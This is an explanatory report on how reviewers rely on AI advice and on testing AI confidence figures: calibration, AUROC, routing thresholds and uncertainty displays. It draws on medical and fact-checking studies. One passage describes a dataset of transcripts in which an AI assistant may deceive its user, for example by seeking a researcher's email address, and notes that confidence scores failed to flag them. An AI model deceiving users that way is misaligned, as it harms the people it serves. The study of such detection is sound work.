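Fogliato and colleagues compared the two procedures in an experiment where participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some participants saw an AI prediction from the start, and others saw it only after answering on their own. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups. But Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) and found that people who answered first followed the AI at closer to the ideal rate, though they were slightly worse at choosing which predictions to follow.

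The office could use separate groups to estimate the tool's net effect, and collect reviewers' first answers in a smaller study to learn how that effect arises.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

A good tool makes few mistakes, so a test of whether reviewers resist bad advice may have to include wrong advice on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the best-known experiment of this kind, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

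| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones rather than with unaided readings, so these figures don't measure relative self-reliance. Some radiologists might have misjudged the 12 mammograms even without a suggestion. The proportion of wrong suggestions was also far higher than in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment is strong evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but it can't establish how often this happens in a clinic.

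Knowing that AI advice can be wrong may not be enough to keep people from being misled by it. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the effect. In another experiment, wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from a human expert or an AI.

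*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested real software with nine radiologists, who looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan once with the software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm.

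| Radiologists' experience | False marks rated "certainly not" an aneurysm, without → with software | Sensitivity per aneurysm, without → with software | Specificity per patient, without → with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 → 7 of 30 | 69% → 100% | 81% → 66% |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 → 14 of 30 | 97% → 97% | 70% → 79% |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 → 19 of 30 | 94% → 97% | 88% → 94% |

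Sensitivity here means recall, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the radiologists correctly cleared. The software helped the inexperienced radiologists find every aneurysm, but it made them suspect aneurysms in healthy vessels. They recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for the false marks with the software and nine without it. Their specificity fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. All three groups read faster with the software, and the average time per scan fell from 179 seconds to 136.

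A radiologist who moves from "certainly not" to "likely not" still reaches the right conclusion, so the extra scans are better evidence of harm than the less confident ratings. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk of ignoring it. Reviewers can therefore act on wrong advice without believing it, and better information about the tool's accuracy may not change what they do then.

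With only three radiologists in each group, the differences between experience levels may partly reflect differences between individual radiologists. Kim and colleagues also told the radiologists to look at the software's marks first, which probably increased its influence.

### False flags and missing flags

An AI assistant can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that readers treat an unmarked image as a sign that nothing is wrong.

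An office should measure resistance to false flags separately from resistance to missing ones. Its tool wrongly flags 95 sound documents a month and fails to flag 10 faulty ones. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the tool's, they would have judged about 93 of the 95 and eight of the 10 correctly on their own. Suppose they dismiss all 93 false flags but miss all eight unflagged errors:

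Relative self-reliance = 93 ÷ (93 + 8) = 92%

This looks excellent, although the reviewers have failed to catch a single error that the tool overlooked.

Eight cases a month are also too few for a precise estimate. If reviewers caught six of the eight, relative self-reliance for missing flags would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 97%. A better tool would make fewer mistakes, so the office would have to wait longer to collect enough of them, unless it added some deliberately.

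### Willingness to follow and ability to tell

Guo and colleagues object to calling every acceptance of wrong advice "over-reliance". The physicians' results illustrate the problem. CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians with its help were right in 82.6%. They would have been right more often if they had accepted all its answers, so in this sense they relied on it too little. But they also accepted wrong advice in 17 of 48 cases, which is over-reliance by the usual definition.

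The contradiction arises because the definition mixes people's willingness to follow advice with their ability to tell good advice from bad. It also relies on hindsight. A reviewer who follows a tool that is right nine times in ten has made a sensible choice, even if the tool turns out to be wrong in that case.

As a remedy, Guo and colleagues propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the person's first answer and the tool's. Over-reliance then means following the tool in a larger share of disagreements than this decision-maker would.

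Suppose the office's reviewers and its tool disagree about 100 documents. For 60 of these, the tool quotes a passage as evidence, and it is right about 54. For the other 40 it has no quote, and it is right about only eight. The ideal decision-maker would follow the tool on the 60 documents with a quote and the reviewers on the other 40. The actual reviewers follow the tool on 50 documents, 40 with a quote and 10 without. If the tool's accuracy within each group does not depend on which documents they choose, the expected results are:

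| Strategy | Documents on which the tool's answer wins | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep the first answer | 0 | 38 |
| Always follow the tool | 100 | 62 |
| Ideal choice for each document | 60 | 86 |
| Ideal choice, but following the tool exactly 50 times | 50 | 78 |
| Actual reviewers | 50 | 64 |

The most that the reviewers could gain by choosing case by case is the difference between the ideal result and the better of the two fixed strategies. Guo and colleagues express each kind of loss as a share of that gain:

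Possible gain = 86 − 62 = 24

Reliance loss = (86 − 78) ÷ 24 = 33%

Discrimination loss = (78 − 64) ÷ 24 = 58%

The reviewers achieve only 8% of the possible gain. They lose a third of it because they follow the tool too rarely, and more than half because they follow it on the wrong documents. Telling them how accurate the tool is overall might reduce the first loss. To reduce the second, they would need to learn that the tool is much less reliable when it has no quote. As Guo and colleagues admit, though, a change that reduces one loss will probably affect the other too.

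The distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with AI advice. Explanations of the advice did not improve their results, and Bansal and colleagues suggested over-reliance as the reason. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the experiment and found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

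The method is hard to apply to real documents because the evaluator has to estimate how well an ideal decision-maker could do. In the example, the only clue is whether the tool gives a quote. Real documents contain many clues, and no two documents are the same. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by treating the right choice for each case as knowable, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases together. The method also assumes that the final decision is either the reviewer's answer or the tool's, so it does not suit a reviewer who edits a suggested comment.

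A simpler check is to compare how often people follow right advice with how often they follow wrong advice. If they cannot tell the difference, the two rates will be equal. In the physician study, the first rate is relative AI reliance, and the second is 100% minus relative self-reliance:

| Physicians' decisions | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.3% | 35.4% | 29 points |
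| A citation seemed supportive | 76.9% | 65.2% | 12 points |
| No citation seemed supportive | 34.0% | 8.0% | 26 points |

The physicians had some ability to tell right advice from wrong. When a citation seemed supportive, they were much more willing to follow CORA, but the difference between how often they followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice was smaller. That decrease is uncertain because few cases had wrong advice.

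Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a new feature can raise accuracy just by persuading people to accept more advice. A November 2026 experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, seems to be an example. It asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, written explanations, or both.

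| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |

People with the fullest display followed more good advice and more bad advice. Seeing the two verdicts separately made them more willing to follow the AI when the verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. The change in how often people rejected wrong advice was not statistically significant across the four displays. But if the observed rates are right, the gain in accuracy depended almost entirely on the AI being right so often. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same behaviour would have produced an accuracy of 55.8% with the simplest display and 56.4% with the fullest.

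## Testing whether the assistant's confidence matches its accuracy

Reviewers could tell good advice from bad more easily if each answer came with an accurate estimate of its chance of being right. Some tools give one, such as "85% confident". Before relying on these estimates, an office has to check whether answers given at 85% are right 85% of the time, and whether wrong answers get lower estimates than right ones. A tool can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

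### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model's confidence in an answer can be measured by combining the probabilities it calculates for the answer's tokens, the small pieces of text it writes in. A common way to combine them is the geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its confidence is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The result depends heavily on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt. Across five small open models and four sets of questions, average confidence was 0.15 after the question alone and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

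The developer can instruct the model to state its confidence as a percentage with each answer. This is possible even with commercial models whose token probabilities are private, but some models do it much better than others. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence was among the best methods for the open model gpt-oss-20b but did not reliably beat random numbers for Qwen3-8B, another open model.

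In *repeated sampling*, the tool answers the same question many times, and its confidence is the share of answers that agree. If 17 of 20 answers are "Not Satisfied", confidence is 85%. For free text, software first has to group the answers that mean the same thing. Twenty answers take about 20 times as much computing as one. A model that makes the same mistake every time will also score 100% confidence.

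A separate, smaller classifier can learn from labelled examples to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. It may read the document or the main model's internal activity. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a classifier that reads internal activity with a forecasting model's stated confidence. Both separated right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, but the classifier's percentages were closer to the model's actual accuracy. When the model's stated confidence was 93%, its forecasts were right only 70% of the time.

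An office that buys a closed commercial tool can't use all of these sources of confidence. Of the 27 methods that *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested on medical consultations, 16 needed access to the model's internals. The office should also be wary of general claims that one source is better than another. Kim and Kang found that, in 8 of 20 settings, changing the prompt changed whether word probabilities or stated confidence was the better source. Whichever source it uses, the office should record the confidence figure with the tool's original answer, since a later summary may leave it out.

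### Calibration, the Brier score and discrimination

*Calibration error* measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The evaluator sorts the answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

Calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band × gap between confidence and accuracy)

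Suppose a tool gives 60 answers at 99% confidence and gets 54 right (90%), and gives 40 answers at 80% confidence and gets 16 right (40%).

Calibration error = 0.6 × (0.99 − 0.90) + 0.4 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.21

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 80% confidence, the squared difference is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for a right answer and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0, and a tool that gave 50% for everything would score 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how the evaluator chooses the confidence bands. A tool gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right.

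*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The tool in the example has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 pairs, and the two tie in (54 × 6) + (16 × 24) = 708. The AUROC is therefore (1,296 + 708/2) / 2,100, or about 0.79.

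AUROC = (1,296 + ½ × 708) ÷ 2,100 = 0.79

The table compares this tool, C, with two others. All three are right on 70 of 100 cases, and B and C give their higher confidence to the same 60 answers. The last column is based on a reviewer who has time to check 40 answers and starts with those given the lowest confidence.

| Tool | Confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Mistakes among the 40 answers checked |
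|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for every case | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 12 of 30, on average |
| B | 90% for 60 cases, 40% for 40 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 24 of 30 |
| C | 99% for 60 cases, 80% for 40 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 24 of 30 |

Tool A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help a reviewer decide where to look. Tool C is badly overconfident and has the worst Brier score, yet it helps the reviewer find twice as many mistakes as tool A does. The office can also *recalibrate* tool C by testing it on labelled cases and then replacing "99%" with 90% and "80%" with 40%, which turns it into tool B. Recalibration can't help tool A, because all of its answers have the same figure.

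Real models can resemble tool C. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of solving, and to estimate that chance for each. On the 87 problems that turned out to be clear and still open, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had given 50% for every problem. But its AUROC was 0.71, and it solved 6 of the 26 problems to which it gave at least 70%, compared with 3 of the other 61. Nine successes are too few for a precise AUROC, but the estimates would still have helped a mathematician decide where to start.

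One model came nearer to tool A in work closer to review. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on questions about folders of financial documents. When the folders contained only relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to all 123 of its answers and was right on 102. Reviewers who checked only answers below 90% would have caught none of its 21 mistakes. Claude Fable 5 gave less than 90% confidence to 26 of its 123 answers, and those 26 included 8 of its 13 mistakes. The test had only 41 questions, which each model answered three times, and its scoring software sometimes rejected right answers written in an unexpected format.

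Calibration scores can also mislead an office choosing between tools. Suppose two tools give 90% confidence to every answer, and one is right 85% of the time and the other 70%. Their calibration errors are 0.05 and 0.20, although neither tool's confidence helps a reviewer tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest comparing two models only on the cases that both got right or both got wrong. In their tests, controlling for accuracy often reversed the ranking.

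### Routing cases by confidence

*Routing* uses confidence to decide which cases people see:

1. Collect cases with a reference standard, and have the tool and the reviewers judge each one separately.
2. Divide the cases at random into a set for choosing the threshold and a set for testing it.
3. On the first set, recalibrate the tool's confidence if necessary and try different thresholds. Keep the one with the best result.
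4. On the second set, accept the tool's answer at or above that threshold and use the reviewers' answer below it.
5. Plot accuracy against the share of cases sent to people.

The second set is needed because the threshold that scores best out of many will do so partly by luck. Suppose the invented office tests routing on 1,000 new documents and, as before, the tool is right on 895 and unaided reviewers are right on 970.

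| Tool's confidence | Documents | Tool right | Reviewers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 600 | 588 | 585 |
| 80% to 94% | 250 | 220 | 245 |
| Below 80% | 150 | 87 | 140 |

Each threshold gives one point on the plot:

| Accept the tool's answer | Share sent to people | Right decisions with routing | Right decisions if people got a random share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0% | 895 | 895 |
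| At 80% or more | 15% | 948 | 906 |
| At 95% or more | 40% | 973 | 925 |
| Never | 100% | 970 | 970 |

The last column is the proper comparison, because sending any documents to better reviewers will raise accuracy. Confidence is useful only to the extent that routing documents by it works better than choosing them at random. Tool A's confidence is always 70%, so the office could do no better than random with it. With a threshold of 95%, the office gets slightly more decisions right than if people read everything, and people read only 40% of the documents.

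The office should draw the same plot for recall. Nobody reads a document when the tool's confidence is above the threshold, so any error the tool misses there will go uncaught.

### Routing on nine datasets

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) tested this procedure on 1,886 questions from nine datasets. The questions covered expert knowledge, fact-finding, long documents, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the study measured its confidence by averaging the percentages it stated when it gave its most common answer. At least three people from a pool of 420 non-experts also answered each question.

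Xu and colleagues left one dataset out of the routing test because the AI answered 98.3% of its questions correctly. They used 40% of the remaining questions to recalibrate confidence and choose thresholds, then tested both on the other 952. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of these, the human majority answer on 49.9%, and the best routing method on 69.3%.

The gain of 0.4 percentage points amounts to four questions, three from a web-search dataset and one from a science dataset. The study was much too small to distinguish a gain of that size from chance. In an earlier fact-checking study, routing raised accuracy by more, from 87.7% to 89.3%.

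The gain was small for two reasons. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing could have added only about nine points. Confidence also did not identify those questions, and the methods left 93% to 99% of answers with the AI.

Low confidence can show that a question is hard for the AI, but sending the question to a person raises accuracy only if the person would do better. On the 122 test questions chosen for the AI's low confidence, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and people's majority answer was right 35.2% of the time, so sending all of them to people would have lowered accuracy slightly. An office therefore has to measure its reviewers' accuracy on the cases it would send them, rather than assume it matches their average.

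Confidence was least useful on the transcripts that might contain deception. The AI judged 77% of them correctly, but the AUROC was about 0.5 for every source of confidence that Xu and colleagues tried. With repeated sampling, recalibration cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.05, but the AUROC stayed at 0.51. The recalibrated figures were much like tool A's, accurate on average but useless for choosing which transcripts a person should read.

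The type of case may be a better guide than confidence. In the web-search dataset, all 12 questions that people got right and the AI got wrong needed only one simple search. In one set of transcripts, people noticed attempts to obtain a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links. Xu and colleagues found these patterns by reading the results afterwards, so a new test would have to confirm them.

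When participants saw the AI's two most likely answers to the low-confidence questions routed to them, their individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but this made them only about as accurate as the AI alone. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

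The participants were not experts, and GPT-5-mini is far weaker than the best current models. Expert reviewers might be right more often when the AI is wrong, while a stronger AI would make fewer mistakes for reviewers to correct.

### Confident AI peer reviewers

*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, December 2025) tested nine open-weight models as reviewers of scientific papers. Each model read the full text of a paper, scored it out of 10, and stated its confidence. The researchers compared the model's score with the median score from human reviewers.

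The models typically scored papers three to five points too high, and their stated confidence was almost always between 70% and 100%, whatever the size of the error. Their errors were largest on the weakest papers, averaging between 4.5 and 6.2 points where people had given a score of 3 or less, compared with about one point or less where people had given 7 or more. An editor who asked people to check only the low-confidence reviews would have missed many of the inflated scores for weak papers.

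More information made the models more confident without making them much more accurate. Five of them had also scored papers from the title, keywords and abstract alone, and their confidence was spread between 50% and 100%. With the full text, they gave almost no low-confidence answers. Four of the five became more accurate, by 0.1 to 0.4 points on average, and the fifth became less accurate by 0.5 points.

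Word probabilities were no more reassuring. Akella and colleagues found that two of the models assigned high probabilities to nearly every token in their reviews. In a long text, these probabilities mostly reflect how predictable the wording is, so they can be high even when the review gives the paper the wrong score.

Human scores are an imperfect reference, since reviewers of the same paper typically differ by a point or more, but such differences can't account for errors of five points. The models are also older and weaker than the best current ones. For one of them, gpt-oss-120b, explicit scoring instructions and more reasoning cut the average error from 1.9 points to 1.1 on a smaller set of papers.

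### A "maybe" class for screening papers

Some tools replace the percentage with a third answer, "maybe". *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* tested this on eight collections of medical papers. GPT-5.4 mini decided from each paper's title and abstract whether to include it in a review, and rated its own confidence as high, medium or low. These ratings were barely better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.53 (0.5 is chance).

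A separate classifier also estimated the probability that each paper belonged in the review. It answered "maybe" when the probabilities of inclusion and exclusion were less than 15 points apart. A paper with a 57% chance of inclusion and a 43% chance of exclusion was therefore a "maybe", but one at 60% and 40% was not. A looser rule widened the class:

| Rule | Papers marked "maybe" | Share of all relevant papers in the "maybe" class |
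|---|---|---|
| Probabilities within 15 points | 14.5% | 21.1% |
| Looser rule | 42.2% | 53.1% |

The narrow class contained 14.5% of the papers and just over a fifth of the relevant ones, only slightly more than the 14.5% expected by chance. The looser rule found more of the relevant papers, but people would have had to read 42.2% of the collection.

The table shows how many relevant papers were in the class, but not how many of the language model's mistakes were. Checking a relevant paper again doesn't help if the model had already included it. The benchmark also gave the "maybe" labels to the language model and not to human reviewers, so it can't show how much a person would have improved the decisions. An office testing a "maybe" class should report the share of the tool's wrong answers that fall within it.

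The benchmark also tested whether the language model could resolve its own uncertain answers. If an answer had less than high confidence or contained words such as "unclear" or "borderline", software sent it back to the model with the classifier's scores and asked it to reconsider. This happened for 22.2% of papers on average, and the model never changed a decision.

The model did not express the most doubt on the topic where it missed the most relevant papers. It expressed doubt about 32.7% of the papers on anti-inflammatory drugs, where it found every relevant paper, but only 6.5% of the papers on ADHD, where it missed 16% of the relevant ones.

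### Checking each type of case and each new version

Good calibration overall can hide bad calibration on every type of case. Suppose a tool gives 80% confidence to its answers on 500 invoices and 500 contracts, and is right on 475 of the invoices and 325 of the contracts. It is right on 800 of the 1,000, so its overall calibration error is zero. But its confidence is 15 points too low on invoices and 15 points too high on contracts. An office that accepted answers with at least 80% confidence without review would accept 175 wrong answers about contracts.

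Both calibration and discrimination can get worse on unfamiliar cases. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a calibration error with repeated sampling of 18 percentage points on familiar kinds of data and 31 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training in calibration reduced these to 10 and 18. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the forecasting model's stated confidence discriminated less well on questions from one unfamiliar news source, with an AUROC of 0.59 compared with about 0.76 on the main test.

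A new version of a model can be more capable and still have worse calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367, worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models and about twice the 0.1875 that a tool would get by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. It was severely overconfident about physical scenes and the exact words of books, but slightly underconfident on questions whose answers it had no way of knowing. Flash-Lite is smaller than some of the models it was compared with, so this does not directly test what happens when a supplier updates a tool.

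Even a new prompt can make an old threshold meaningless. In Kim and Kang's experiment, changing the prompt raised average confidence and increased the AUROC of word probabilities from 0.57 to 0.76, so it changed the ranking of the answers as well as the scale. After any change to the model or the prompt, the office should rerun the same labelled cases and compare, for each type of case, the share of answers above the threshold and how many of those are right before and after the change.

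Suppose the office's supplier releases a new version that is right on 920 of the 1,000 documents, up from 895. The old version had at least 95% confidence on 600 documents and was wrong on 12 of them. The new version is that confident on 900 and wrong on 63 of those. If the office keeps its 95% threshold, final accuracy will fall from 97.3% to at most 93.7%, even though the tool is more accurate.

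## How the display of uncertainty changes reviewers' decisions

Even an accurate confidence figure may not help reviewers, because they can ignore or misread it. If the invented office's tool puts "60% confident" beside an answer, one reviewer may open the file to check, while another may decide the answer is probably right and move on. People may also react only slightly. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI advising them was highly certain, and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was not. Explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

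A tool can present the same doubt in many ways. Suppose a court assistant is unsure whether a declaration supports the date of a debtor's last payment:

| Display | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Number | "Satisfied (60% confident)" |
| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but this seems to be satisfied" |
| Highlighted words | "Satisfied", with the date in the explanation shaded red |
| Doubt for each claim | "Complaint gives a date: 98%. Declaration supports it: 60%" |
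| Set of possible answers | "Satisfied or Not Satisfied" |
| Evidence without a verdict | The relevant sentences and page links, with no answer |
| Reviewer's judgment first | Nothing, until the reviewer has recorded an answer |

### Numbers and hedges

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that people who saw an AI's confidence score for each case were more likely to accept its high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes this result and a later one, in which people's acceptance of advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence.

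In the best-known test of verbal hedges, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". Later papers describe the result differently. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that the first-person hedge reduced reliance on wrong answers and that an impersonal version worked less well. Poelitz and colleagues report that hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. The difference matters because a hedge that makes people doubt every answer equally does not help them find the wrong ones.

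Poelitz and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model, GPT-4.1, tries to pick it out from 24 similar ones. They showed 210 people recordings of these exchanges and asked how they would respond to each choice. The AI had picked the right piece about 36% of the time.

| What people saw | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
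| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 22 points |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong choices | 74% | 36% | 37 points |
| The same, with hedges based on the AI's own doubt | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Original message and a view of the puzzle | 65% | 30% | 35 points |

Hedges that the researchers placed using the answer key helped people almost as much as seeing the puzzle did, but a working tool would have no answer key. In the realistic version, the software added a hedge when the model's stated probabilities were spread over many pieces. It hedged 29 wrong choices and 13 right ones, a precision of 69%. About 64% of all the choices were wrong, so hedging at random would have been almost as precise.

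People who saw the realistic hedges accepted the 13 hedged right choices 49% of the time, compared with 87% for people who saw only the description. For wrong choices without a hedge, the rates were 62% and 56%. People may have taken the absence of a hedge as a sign that the choice was right. The overall differences between the two groups were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the realistic hedges did harm, but it gives no evidence that they helped.

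A model's own wording is not a safe guide either. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that phrases such as "I think" and "probably" depend heavily on context and do not reliably match the model's internal confidence. Before testing hedges on reviewers, an office should therefore check that they appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

### Doubt about the whole answer, each step or each word

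A long answer can contain both solid and shaky claims, so it seems sensible to show the reviewer which parts are uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people, none of them medical workers, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. The AI got four questions right and four wrong. One group saw no uncertainty display. A second saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded in red. Everyone could open the links in the answer or search the web.

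| Doubt shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each step | 82% | 52% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Shading words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, possibly because the unshaded words looked trustworthy by comparison. Agreement rose by about six points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so accuracy did not improve. Some participants said the shading guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise".

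A diagram showing uncertainty for each step did not change agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without the diagram, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. Some of the checking they skipped may have been unnecessary, because they searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and only 16% of those it got right. But they were no more accurate than the group without the diagram.

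Scores for the whole answer and scores for each step both made people less confident in their own answers. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, the time people took or their confidence in the AI.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of where the uncertainty appears, because the three displays also differed in how they looked and how the uncertainty was calculated. The researchers deliberately did not correct the model's overconfidence, and better estimates might have helped more. The questions were hard for lay people to check. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right.

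### Sets of possible answers

A *prediction set* lists every answer that the tool rates as plausible. In a common method called *conformal prediction*, the tool scores each possible answer, and the developer uses labelled cases to set a cut-off score so that the list includes the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Suppose the cut-off is 0.20, and the office's tool scores "wrong total" at 0.55, "missing receipt" at 0.30 and "wrong date" at 0.15. The reviewer sees "wrong total" and "missing receipt" because both score above the cut-off. In a clearer case, the reviewer would see only one answer.

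The 90% rate is an average over all cases. If the set contains the right answer for 95% of 900 ordinary documents but only 45% of 100 unusual ones, it still contains the right answer for 900 of the 1,000. Sets also add little when there are only two possible answers, because a set that contains both "accept" and "reject" only signals uncertainty.

Human experiments in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) support the idea that people can use prediction sets well. The paper notes that an earlier test used hand-picked images that favoured the method. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) is more cautious, because it is still unclear how sets affect decisions compared with other displays of uncertainty, or how people should best use them. A reviewer could choose only from the set, or could treat it as a hint and consider other answers too. Choosing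 only from the set guarantees a mistake whenever the right answer is missing. A test should therefore tell reviewers which rule to follow, and report separate results for cases where the set left out the right answer.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

*Human-AI Complementarity* contains the most detailed comparison of displays. Google DeepMind researchers asked people to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini chatbot were accurate, using 1,918 sentences from late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence, and the majority label was used as the reference answer.

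The AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers measured its confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and using the correctly formatted answers.

In the first round, 475 people working without the AI were right 75.1% of the time, and the AI was right 87.7% of the time. Taking the majority vote of several people for each sentence raised human accuracy to 80.6%, still below the AI's. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right on 60.5% and the human majority on 71.3%. Using the majority's answers for those sentences gained about 30 right answers and raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they measured the gain on, so some of the gain may be luck, although a range of other thresholds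 also beat the AI alone.

A second round tested what people should see when they judged the low-confidence sentences. There were ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. Some had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the average accuracy of individual ratings on the 280 sentences for three of the groups. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

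| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Search results with selected quotes were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the AI was right but misled them badly when it was wrong.

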